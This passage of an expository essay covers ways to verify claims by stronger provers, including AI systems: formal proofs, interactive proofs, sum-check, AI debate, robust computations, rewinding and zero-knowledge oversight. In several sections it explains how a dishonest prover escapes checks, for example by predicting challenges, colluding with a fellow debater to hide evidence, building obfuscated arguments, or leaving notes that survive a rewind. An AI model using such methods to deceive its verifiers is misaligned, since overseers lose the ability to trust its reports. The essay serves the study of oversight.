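Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a larger project. Agents wrote over 1.2 million lines of Lean to specify the encryption in the messaging app Signal, and 5.3 million more to show that the compiled program matches the specification. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review, which saves a lot of reading. But an agent that misinterprets a requirement may not detect its mistake, and so may not flag that requirement for review.

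### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying the same approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

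Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification is that blood sugar never falls below a dangerous level. The verifier proves that the system's doses meet the specification in every case the equations allow, and a small checker confirms the proof.

Even a correct proof may not show that the pump is safe. Alcohol can lower blood sugar, and the equations may leave it out. The specification also has a gap, because a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies it while the patient's blood sugar rises to a dangerous level. A doctor would notice that gap at once. The missing alcohol is harder to notice, because there is no complete list of what affects blood sugar to check the equations against.

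Later in 2024, Andrew Dickson made the general objection that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee something only about a model. Models of human bodies or societies are rough approximations, and nobody can make the measurements of starting conditions that even a perfect model would need. He concluded that strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world are not available.

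Supporters of the proposal accept the first point. Nora Ammann, one of its authors, replied in 2025 that the guarantees were always relative to a model. Engineers already certify aircraft this way, and writing the assumptions down helps because others can then challenge them. A model can also give a range for how quickly insulin works instead of an exact value, and the proof then covers every value in the range. A monitor can compare the patient's readings with the model's predictions and, when they disagree, switch to a simple backup that a doctor has approved.

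These replies are convincing for an insulin pump but much less so for a general assistant that deals with millions of people. The pump acts in one way, and a sensor measures the result within minutes. An assistant can affect people in ways that no sensor measures, and some harms appear only after it is too late for a backup to help.

A system that searches thoroughly for the best action according to the model tends to find harmful actions that the model wrongly rates as excellent. A long record of accurate predictions is weak evidence against this, because the record covers ordinary actions and the search tends to select unusual ones. The bug in Lean's kernel went unnoticed for the same reason. Wide ranges in the model reduce the risk, but if they are too wide, no useful action passes.

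Large formal proofs used to take experts years to write, and AI agents now write them in days. Agents can also draft world models, but a proof checker can only verify that a proof follows from the model. Somebody has to run experiments to find out whether the model is accurate.

### The competence the auditor needs

An auditor with a perfect proof checker must still understand the statement, but needn't be able to prove it. The people who approved the Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had to know what the zeta function is and how Lean handles a missing value, but not how to prove the hypothesis, which nobody knows. Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes only school algebra and a little Lean.

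An auditor of software must know what users will do with a program and how attackers will abuse it. None of that is in the code, and the prover may know more about it than the auditor. For a system that acts in the world, the auditor must know what the formal model leaves out. A doctor may notice such omissions better than an AI system that is much better at mathematics, but only as long as the doctor knows more about the patient.

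## How a weak verifier can question a strong prover

A proof checker reads every line, so checking a very long proof, like the one about Pythagorean triples, takes a lot of computing power. An auditor that tolerates a tiny chance of error can often do far less work than the prover. After the prover gives an answer, the auditor tests it at random. Computer scientists usually call this kind of auditor a verifier.

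### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, you pair every row of A with every column of B, multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, for a total of a billion. Methods with fewer steps exist, but the fastest one known isn't practical, according to *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023).

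In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check a matrix product. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover returns a table C with 51 in place of 50.

The verifier tosses a coin for each column to decide whether to include it. It adds up the included columns of C, then adds up the same columns of B and multiplies A by the resulting column. If C is correct, the two results match, because adding the columns before multiplying by A gives the same result as adding them after.

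If the coins select both columns, the columns of C add up to (41, 94). The columns of B add up to (11, 15), and multiplying A by this sum gives (41, 93), so the verifier rejects. If the coins select only the first column, both results are (19, 43) and the verifier misses the mistake. The verifier therefore catches this mistake exactly when the second coin selects the second column, which happens half the time.

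Even if a larger table has many mistakes that partly cancel, the chance of missing them all is at most one half. Take any wrong entry and suppose the coins for all the other columns have already landed. Including the wrong entry's column changes the gap between the two answers in that row by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both with and without that column, so at least one result of the last coin exposes the prover.

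A wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds, each with fresh coin tosses. Each round takes a million multiplications and some additions, so the verifier does 20 million multiplications where the prover did a billion. The bound holds for every wrong table, even one from a prover that knows exactly how the test works, because the verifier tosses the coins only after it has the table.

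### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, made tests like this into a general notion, the program checker. It receives one input and the program's answer, and it may also run the program on other inputs. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives two conditions:

1. If the program is right on every input, the program checker accepts.
2. If the program is wrong on this input, the program checker rejects with enormous probability.

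If the program is right on this input but wrong on some others, the conditions allow the program checker to either accept or reject. Its acceptance therefore doesn't show whether the program is right on other inputs.

Blum and Kannan's definition also requires the program checker to be faster than the program, not counting the time the program spends answering the checker's questions. Without this rule, a second program for the same problem would qualify as a checker, and it could easily contain the same mistake as the first.

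A program checker can even confirm that something doesn't exist. Suppose a program reports that no renaming of points would make two networks identical. The checker secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, renames its points at random, and asks the program whether the result can be renamed to match the first network. If the two networks really are different, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin picked the first. If they are actually the same, the renamed copy could equally have come from either one, so the program's answer matches the coin only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the risk of accepting a wrong answer to less than one in a million.

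No known short written certificate works for every pair of different networks. But a prover that reports finding no match can still support that report by answering questions. In *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, Mori and Itoh describe program checking as an application of interactive proofs, which generalize this kind of questioning.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof begins with an input x and the prover's claim that some function has the value y at x. The prover and the verifier then exchange messages, and the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier may use random numbers, but its running time must stay within a fixed power of the input's length. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, as did László Babai, for different reasons.

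The *completeness error* is the largest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from a prover that follows the rules. The soundness error, as before, is the largest chance that any prover, however powerful, gets a false claim accepted. In Thaler's definition, both errors must be at most 1/3. The exact number doesn't matter, because the verifier can reduce the errors by repeating the exchange. If true claims always pass, the verifier can require the prover to pass every time, and 13 repetitions bring a soundness error of 1/3 below one in a million.

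Both the conversation and the randomness are necessary. If the verifier's questions were predictable, the prover could write out the entire conversation in advance, and the verifier could read it like an ordinary proof. A verifier with random numbers but no conversation can save time, as Freivalds' test does, but most researchers believe it can't check a larger class of problems than ordinary written proofs allow.

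### The sum-check protocol

The most useful interactive proof is the sum-check protocol of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. In it, the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

Take g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 3y, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 6, so the true total is 11. An honest prover and the verifier proceed as follows.

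1. The prover claims 11 and sends 5X + 3, which is supposed to be g(X,0) + g(X,1).
2. The verifier tries 0 and 1 for X and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed. It then picks a random challenge from 0 to 16, say 4. Since 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17, the prover now has to show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 6.
3. The prover sends 7Y + 8, which is supposed to be g(4,Y).
4. The verifier tries 0 and 1 for Y and gets 8 + 15 = 23, which is again 6. It picks another challenge, say 5, and 7 × 5 + 8 = 43 gives 9.
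5. The verifier works out g(4,5) for itself. It is 20 + 8 + 15 = 43, which is also 9, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. It can't send 5X + 3, because the verifier would get 11 and reject at once. It might instead send 6X + 3, which passes the first check because 3 + 9 = 12. With the challenge 4, this gives 27, which is 10 modulo 17, instead of the correct 6. The prover then has to defend the false claim that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 10. It might send 11Y + 8, which passes because 8 + 19 = 27, or 10 modulo 17. With the challenge 5, this gives 63, which is 12 modulo 17, but the verifier calculates g(4,5) itself and gets 9, so it rejects.

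The prover would have had a chance to escape detection if the verifier had happened to pick 0 as its challenge. The false line 6X + 3 and the true line 5X + 3 both equal 3 at X = 0, so the prover could have answered truthfully from then on. The prover may choose a different false line, but two different lines modulo 17 agree at no more than one of the 17 possible challenges. Its chance of escaping is therefore at most 1/17 in each round, and at most 2/17, about 12%, over the two rounds.

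Thaler shows that the soundness error is at most v × d divided by the number of possible challenges, where v is the number of variables and d is the highest power of any one variable. Practical systems use 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges, which makes the error negligible.

The small example saves the verifier no work, since it could have added up the four values itself. But the number of values doubles with each extra variable, while the protocol gets only one round longer. With 40 variables, each raised to at most the second power, the total is a sum of more than a trillion values. The prover sends 120 numbers, and the verifier does a few quick checks and evaluates the polynomial once. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, the chance that a false total passes is less than one in 10³⁶.

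The verifier also needs no skill at asking questions, because its questions are random numbers. It doesn't have to guess which of the trillion terms the prover got wrong, because a single wrong term changes the total. To pass the first check with a wrong total, the prover must send a polynomial that differs from the true one at almost every possible challenge. So for calculations of this kind, an auditor who doesn't know the field can still question the prover effectively.

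### From sums to logic

Many problems that don't look like sums can be translated into sums. The five conditions on a, b and c that no assignment satisfies are one example. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, and "not-b or not-c" becomes 1 − bc. The product of all five translated conditions is 1 for an assignment that satisfies every condition and 0 for any other. Adding this product over the eight assignments counts the satisfying ones, so the claim that there are none becomes the claim that the sum is 0.

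A prover can defend that claim with the sum-check protocol, using a prime larger than the number of assignments so that only a count of 0 leaves the remainder 0 when divided by it. The conversation is short even for long lists of conditions. Some lists without a solution probably have no short written proof, so questioning the prover seems to let a weak verifier check claims that it couldn't check by reading a proof.

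Adi Shamir extended the method of Lund and his colleagues to a much larger class of problems called PSPACE. It contains every problem that a program can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, even if the program takes exponentially long. His theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

For example, suppose the prover claims that White can force a win within 50 moves in some board game. A written proof needs a reply to every move Black might make at each turn, so it soon becomes too long to read. Playing against the prover isn't a good test, since a weak player may lose from a winning position. But the verifier can turn the claim into a statement about polynomials and question the prover with random numbers, which doesn't require playing the game well.

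For any problem in PSPACE, a fast verifier that uses random numbers can check the answers of a prover with unlimited computing power. More computing power may help the prover find the right answer, but it doesn't raise the bound on its chance of getting a false answer accepted.

### Provers that have to finish

The prover's computation must also be feasible. In the Pythagorean problem, each number up to 7,825 has its own true-or-false variable, so an honest prover that followed the sum-check protocol directly would have to add up 2⁷⁸²⁵ terms. The solver avoided checking every case by ruling out huge numbers of them together, but the protocol does not use that shortcut. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* notes that the amount of computation required of the prover limits the practical use of the older protocols, though they can still work when the prover already has some information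 that the verifier lacks.

In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) describe a protocol, first published in 2008, for computations that a server could actually carry out. It is efficient for both sides: the prover's running time stays within a fixed power of the size of the computation, and the verifier's grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

The protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each layer does simple arithmetic on the results of the one below. The prover's first claim is about the top layer, which holds the output. A sum-check reduces this to a claim about one random combination of the values in the next layer down. Another sum-check reduces that claim to one about the layer below it, and so on until the claim concerns only the input. The verifier has the input, so it can check this last claim directly.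 The verifier never sees most of the values in the layers between.

Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, gives the costs for a circuit with S operations in d layers and an input of length n:

| Cost | Bound |
|---|---|
| Prover's time | A fixed power of S |
| Verifier's time | n times a fixed power of d and log S |
| Length of all messages | d times a fixed power of log S |
| Soundness error | 1/100 |

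The logarithm makes the verifier fast, since log S is only about 40 for a trillion operations. But the verifier's savings also depend heavily on the number of layers. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes 20 layers, so the verifier saves a lot of work. If a program takes a billion steps and each one needs the result of the step before, the circuit has at least a billion layers and this protocol saves little or nothing.

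Protocols that were efficient in theory also took a long time to become practical. Thaler recalls that in straightforward implementations of the early general-purpose protocols, the prover would have needed trillions of years even for very short computations. The overhead has fallen enormously since about 2010 but remains fairly high, especially for the prover.

### Two provers in separate rooms

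A verifier can check more by questioning two provers instead of one, as long as the provers can't tell each other what it asked. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, so they could be copies of the same program.

A verifier benefits from questioning two provers separately, as police do with two suspects. A single prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions. But if the verifier sometimes asks both provers about the same point, neither can tell which of its answers the verifier will compare, so their safest strategy is to agree on every answer in advance. Those answers can form a written proof of exponential length, which the verifier would never have time to read, so it tests the proof in a few random places.

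In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that several provers can convince a fast verifier of exactly the claims in NEXP, the class of claims with proofs of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time. This result, MIP = NEXP, covers all of PSPACE and probably much more. It holds only if the provers cannot communicate, because provers who share the verifier's questions can act as one. In debate, by contrast, the two provers hear each other's answers and defend opposite claims.

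### Replacing the conversation with a certificate

A conversation convinces only the verifier that took part. Anyone else who reads the record has to trust that the challenges were random and that the prover didn't know them in advance. A common remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover computes each challenge by applying a hash function to its own earlier messages. The hash function scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to control. The prover can then write out both sides of the conversation, and anyone can check it later.

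With 17 possible challenges this would be useless, because the prover could privately try false polynomials until the hash function produced a challenge that let it escape detection. No existing computer could come close to finishing that search with 2¹²⁸ possible challenges.

In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali showed that hash functions used in roughly this way could give every computation a short certificate of its correctness. These certificates have a weaker kind of soundness, called computational soundness, which means that convincing certificates for false claims exist, but finding one should take an impractical amount of computing power. An auditor who relies on them therefore has to assume a limit on the prover's strength, including its ability to find a weakness in the hash function. Sum-check with live challenges doesn't require this assumption.

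### What the guarantee rests on

All these protocols need an exact mathematical description of the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the classical results don't apply to a computation that consults human judgement or the web. The sum-check example suggests why. The original question concerned only zeros and ones, but the verifier had to evaluate g at 4 and 5. It could do so because g is a formula, but a lawyer's yes-or-no opinions on the clauses of a contract have no values at those points.

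The prover must also be unable to predict the challenges. If it knew that the first challenge would be 4, it could claim a false total of 12 and send the constant polynomial 6. This polynomial passes the first check, because 6 + 6 = 12, and has the correct value, 6, at the challenge. The prover could then answer the second round honestly, and the verifier would always accept the false total. In sum-check, the verifier can reveal each challenge once the prover has sent its polynomial for that round, but in the test with two networks, it must keep the result of the coin flip secret until the program has answered.

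Finally, the verifier must carry out every step correctly. In the small example, it should confirm that each message is a line, with no squares or higher powers. If it skips this check, the prover can send a polynomial of degree 16 that agrees with 5X + 3 everywhere except at 0, where it equals 4 instead of 3. The verifier gets 4 + 8 = 12, as claimed, and the false claim goes undetected unless the first challenge is 0. Skipping the check therefore raises the prover's chance of success from at most 2/17 to at least 16/17.

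Mistakes like this occur in practice. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Google used a cryptographic proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to produce a proof that passed verification, showing that the firm knew an even faster algorithm when it had none.

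### Proving which model ran

The same methods can prove that a particular AI model produced a particular output. They suit neural networks well because a network's calculations consist largely of matrix multiplications. A company could publish a hash of its model's parameters, which commits the company to one model without revealing it. It could then send each answer with a proof that this model computed the answer from the customer's question. The customer would then know that the company hadn't substituted a cheaper model or altered the answer.

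But the proof doesn't show that the answer is right, because the exact specification in this case is the model itself, including its mistakes. If the model recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, a valid proof confirms that the model recommended that dose.

A proof of execution is more informative if the program it covers is an auditor. Wang and colleagues ran nanoda, the independent checker for Lean, inside a system that produces such proofs. The recipient learns that nanoda accepted a proof of a stated theorem, without seeing the proof. For the theorem that n + m = m + n, producing the certificate took 16 minutes and verifying it took 276 milliseconds, while Lean can check the original proof in 2.6 milliseconds. For a theorem this small, the only real benefits are that the proof stays secret and that the certificate is 4 kilobytes, compared with 61 kilobytes for the proof. The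 certificate also doesn't protect against faults in the checker. If someone had used the version of nanoda that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the certificate would have correctly confirmed that nanoda accepted it.

Another approach is to train the model to prove that its answers are right. Chen and colleagues describe work by Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum on *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then defend the answer to a verifier in an interactive proof. This works only for problems that already have such a proof. The verifier's soundness doesn't depend on how well the model was trained, so a badly trained model will often fail to get its correct answers accepted, but it is no more likely to get a wrong one accepted.

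## Extending interactive proofs to questions settled by judgement

Suppose a company must hand over its emails in a lawsuit, except those that a particular lawyer would call privileged. An AI system sorts 1,048,576 emails and reports that none is privileged. Asking the lawyer about each email and counting how often she says yes would, by definition, give the right answer. But sum-check can't verify this count, because the lawyer's opinions have no formula. Complexity theorists treat her as an *oracle*, which anyone can question without seeing how it reaches its answers. A laboratory test or the web can also be an oracle.

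### Why a single prover can get away with it

Suppose the verifier has time to ask the lawyer about 1,000 emails and can exchange any messages it likes with the prover. If no email is privileged, an honest prover must be able to convince it. If one email is privileged, a dishonest prover can pretend that it isn't and send exactly the messages the honest prover would have sent. The verifier can notice only by asking the lawyer about that email. If it could be any of the million, the chance that the verifier asks about it is about 0.1%, whatever questions it puts to the prover.

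A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. If there are exponentially many emails, the example shows that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because a program with little memory can still go through all of them, but no fast verifier can check its result by questioning a single prover. In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that efficient verification with one prover is impossible for oracle computations in general, even if the verifier only has to guard against provers with limited computing power.

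Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in the same year that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is right for most of what people ask AI systems to do, but a little too strong as a general rule, because some useful claims, such as theorems, involve no judgement.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei added a second prover who argues the other side, and made the verifier a judge. In the example, the opponent names the privileged email, the judge asks the lawyer about it, and the debate ends.

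The opponent can't refute most false claims by naming a single counterexample. For example, if the prover claims that 41,300 of the emails are privileged, the debate goes as follows.

1. The prover splits the emails into two halves and states a count for each, say 21,000 and 20,300.
2. The judge confirms that the two counts add up to 41,300.
3. The opponent picks the half whose count it disputes, and the prover splits that half in the same way.
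4. After 20 splits, one email is left, and the prover's count for it is 0 or 1. The judge asks the lawyer.

If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, because they add up to it. An honest opponent picks a wrong count each time, so the debate ends at an email the prover is wrong about. If the total is right, an honest prover gives the true count at every split, so the debate ends at a true claim whichever counts the opponent picks. The judge therefore reads one path through a tree with a million endpoints, does 20 additions and asks the lawyer one question.

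The method depends on the opponent choosing which half to examine at each step. If the judge chose at random, a prover that was wrong about one email could confine the error to one half each time, and the judge would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Sum-check solves this problem with polynomials, while debate relies on an opponent who knows where the error is. The lawyer therefore only has to give an opinion on an email.

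The same idea works for any long computation. The prover states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and the opponent chooses which half of the run to dispute. Repeating this for 40 rounds narrows a trillion steps to one. If that step is a question to the oracle, the judge puts it to the oracle. With provers of unlimited computing power, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that this result does relativize.

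*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) defines the two halves of the guarantee separately. An honest prover wins against every opponent if the claim is true, and an honest opponent wins against every prover if it is false. Neither half covers a debate in which both sides are dishonest. For example, if two copies of one model both hid the privileged email, the judge would have nothing to decide.

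Irving and his co-authors hoped that training each debater to win would make honesty the best strategy, because lying is harder than refuting a lie. They acknowledged that this might not always hold. The debaters also need roughly equal abilities, and the lawyer has to be right about the last email. If she misjudges one email in 100 and a dishonest prover knows which ones, it can put its only false count on one of them.

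### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An honest opponent also has to know which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how the opponent can be unable to tell, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose N is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, and the prover claims that N has no factor between 2 and the square root of N. The prover supports the claim by repeatedly splitting the range in half. The opponent can run a quick test that shows N isn't prime, and therefore that the claim is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, so at each split the opponent has to guess which half contains one. After about 1,000 guesses, the debate reaches a single number that almost certainly doesn't divide N. The judge does the division, finds no error and decides for the prover.

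The prover didn't need to know the factors either, only to give an argument so long that nobody could find the flaw. If N had been prime, the debate would have looked the same, so the judge learns nothing from the opponent's failure to find a flaw. The judge could refuse all arguments of this length, but some true claims may have no shorter argument.

In this case the opponent could win by showing the judge the primality test. In a dispute about engineering or medicine, the opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but no short argument to show the judge.

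### Agreeing on the procedure first

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published *doubly efficient debate*, in which honest debaters need only a realistic amount of computing power. The debaters argue about the output of a procedure whose steps, including any questions to people, are fixed beforehand. Each honest debater runs the whole procedure once. If the prover's record departs from the correct one, the opponent names the first wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Even vastly more computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because it can't change the procedure's correct next step.

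This prevents obfuscation if the procedure is short enough to run. The primality test meets this condition, but the prover's argument about factors doesn't, because trying every possible factor of N would take about 10³⁰⁰ steps.

People also give different answers to the same question on different days. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version of the protocol for this case. At each step, the prover states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1. The opponent may stop the debate at any step, and the judge then asks the oracle the disputed question repeatedly to see who is right. Telling 50% from 51% takes about 10,000 answers, so the judge can't settle very small differences. The procedure must therefore be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every probability in the oracle's answers shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result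 shifts by at most K times that amount. If K is small, the errors the judge can't detect won't add up to a wrong result.

In practice, the most important condition is that somebody has written a procedure for answering the question, and nobody has written one for deciding whether a new theory of ageing is right. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem for their own protocols too, since these assume that the computation is already specified and the verifier only lacks the power to run it.

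### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

The same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 for arguments that the prover constructs itself. The prover breaks its claim into steps, as before. The opponent now only estimates how likely each step is to be true, and no longer has to say which step is false. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step.

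Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to hold, but one is false and neither side knows which. The opponent rates every step 99.9% likely, which gives the conclusion a probability of only 37% if the steps are independent. The prover needs to show that some estimate is badly wrong, but it can't, because the estimate for each true step is off by only 0.1 percentage points and the prover doesn't know which step is false. So the opponent no longer loses just because it can't find the flaw.

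However, an honest prover whose 1,000 steps are all true would face the same estimates and be just as stuck. The guarantee for true claims therefore applies only if the prover has a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the estimates hardly affect the conclusion. Under that condition, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent. Long mathematical proofs are the obvious example of arguments that aren't stable, though a proof checker can check those. It is much less clear whether important claims about the world usually have stable arguments.

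### One prover and a robust computation

All these debates need one honest side. Chen and colleagues instead restrict the computation. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the AI system reports that fewer than 10% of the emails are privileged, and the true share is 4%. More than 60,000 of the lawyer's answers would have to change before the report became false, so the output would stay the same even if nearly 6% of the answers were wrong.

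A prover must then falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers to get a wrong result accepted, so random checks will probably find a false answer. The simplest protocol has three steps.

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short hash of the record.
2. It proves, with a method based on hash functions, that it knows a record which matches the hash and leads to the claimed result.
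3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they belong to the hashed record, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

Because the prover sends the hash first, it can't correct the entries that the verifier picks. If 6% of the entries are false, 34 random checks miss all of them about 12% of the time, and 340 checks miss all of them less than one time in a billion.

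The hash protects the verifier only against provers that can't break it. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that withstands provers with unlimited computing power, but it is more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the lawyer may be asked about a penalty clause only if she reads an earlier clause as covering subcontractors. The prover could then choose among many slightly false records, each leading to different later questions. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum for each stage of questions. Two different records close to the right one never have the same checksum, so sending the checksums commits the prover to one of them.

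Robustness is a heavy restriction, and it excludes the claim at the start of this section, because one privileged email among a million makes "none is privileged" false. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That reduces the harm from human error, but it doesn't help here. If 101 lawyers judge each email, a prover can hide the privileged one by changing 51 of the answers about it, which is an even smaller fraction of all the answers than one in a million. The verifier would need more checks than there are emails to catch this, while an honest opponent would need to name only one email.

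Chen and colleagues' second protocol works when the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. It doesn't require the computation to be robust, and the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions and the answers, respectively. It then proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks a random point u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle about G(u). If any recorded answer is false, F(u) will almost certainly differ from the oracle's reply. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 20 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance that they agree despite a false answer is less than one in 10³¹.

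As with sum-check, the difficulty is that the oracle must answer G(u), which is usually a meaningless point between real questions. A lawyer can't calculate such an answer, although someone who holds a database can, because any table of values extends to a low-degree polynomial.

### Rewinding the prover

People who run an AI model can save its state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, so that the model has no memory of the first. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in place of the hash.

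The prover computes an encoded record of the oracle's answers and every intermediate result but doesn't send it. For each symbol the verifier reads, it restores the prover to the moment when the record was complete and asks for that symbol. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the prover can do no better than if it had written out the whole record in advance. Questioning two provers in separate rooms has a similar effect.

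The encoding lets the verifier check the whole record by reading a few symbols. A false result can then get through in three ways:

- The record isn't close to any valid one, but the verifier's test misses this. The chance is at most 1/12.
- The record is close to a valid one, but the verifier reads some of its entries wrongly. The chance is again at most 1/12.
- The record contains more than a fraction ε of false answers, but a random sample of about 1.8/ε entries includes none of them. The chance is at most 1/6.

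Together these come to 1/3, and repeating the protocol makes the chance as small as the verifier likes.

The table compares the protocols for robust computations. The input has length n and the output has length m. The computation makes ℓ queries to the oracle in d stages, where the queries in each stage may depend on earlier answers, and it has D layers in total. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

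| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time | Provers it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | d/ε | d × (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any |
| Chen and colleagues, with hashing | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Those that can't break the hash |
| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε | Those that remember nothing after a rewind |

With rewinding, the verifier also has to read the description of the computation once, but it can reuse this work for every later input. The prover's running time is proportional to the size of the computation, plus about 1/ε.

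Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The oracle is a small neural network that predicts a digit from six of its pixels, like the judge in a 2018 debate experiment. It is right 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the network on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reports whether more than half of the predictions are a particular digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million.

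At every size, the verifier needed a median of between 74 and 80 questions (over up to 50 images), with a chance of error below one in a trillion. For 67 million sets it took 1.9 milliseconds, while running the computation directly took about 16 milliseconds. Below about seven million sets, running it directly was faster. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. Both methods looked up the network's guesses in a table. If every question required running a large model or asking a person, the verifier would save much more time.

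The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses, but it doesn't show that this task requires the protocol. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about 80 sets itself. A prover becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier then can't tell which questions to ask without running the computation. The experiment also used images on which the network's majority was clear, and it treated saving and restoring the prover as using no resources, which wouldn't be true for a large model.

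A verifier that can rewind the prover needs neither an honest opponent nor a limit on the prover's intelligence. But it must completely control the machine the prover runs on. If the prover can write a note to a file that the rewind doesn't restore, or send a message to another program, it can find out what the verifier has already asked, and the guarantee no longer holds. Such control is easy for a model on an isolated server, but hard for an agent that needs the internet to do its work.

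### Checking without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the verifier shouldn't see the evidence. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and reports that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a physician's answers about the records support this conclusion, but has no right to read the records. A *zero-knowledge* protocol would convince the employer that the claim is true without revealing anything else.

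Chiesa and colleagues prove that no such protocol works for every oracle computation, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself. For example, suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test, but wants to keep its structure secret. A company without such a molecule could pick a structure at random, pretend that it passed, and send the messages an honest company would send about it. A verifier that never tests this structure sees the same thing in both cases, so it must accept both companies or reject both. To tell them apart, it has to test the structure, which requires knowing what the structure is.

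An opponent doesn't help. If the opponent knows the secret, a dishonest one can pass it to the judge. If the opponent doesn't know the secret, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the single verifier.

Having the oracle sign its answers solves this problem. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The laboratory signs each result together with the question. The company keeps the signed results secret and uses standard zero-knowledge methods to prove that it has a complete record, with every signature valid, that leads to the claimed conclusion. Checking signatures is an ordinary calculation, so the proof involves no oracle. The verifier does little work and never contacts the laboratory.

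This works for every oracle computation, including ones that aren't robust, and it needs no honest opponent. The verifier must instead trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its key secret. The verifier must also assume that the prover can't forge signatures or break the hash function used in the proof.

Chiesa and colleagues present signatures as another approach to overseeing AI systems, apart from privacy. For a database or a model, trusted hardware could sign millions of answers with little effort. Human judgement would take much more work, because the record needs a genuine signature for every answer. To certify that none of the million emails is privileged, the lawyer would have to read and sign for all of them. In a debate, the debaters could predict her answers, and she would read one email.

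## Auditors that are sometimes wrong

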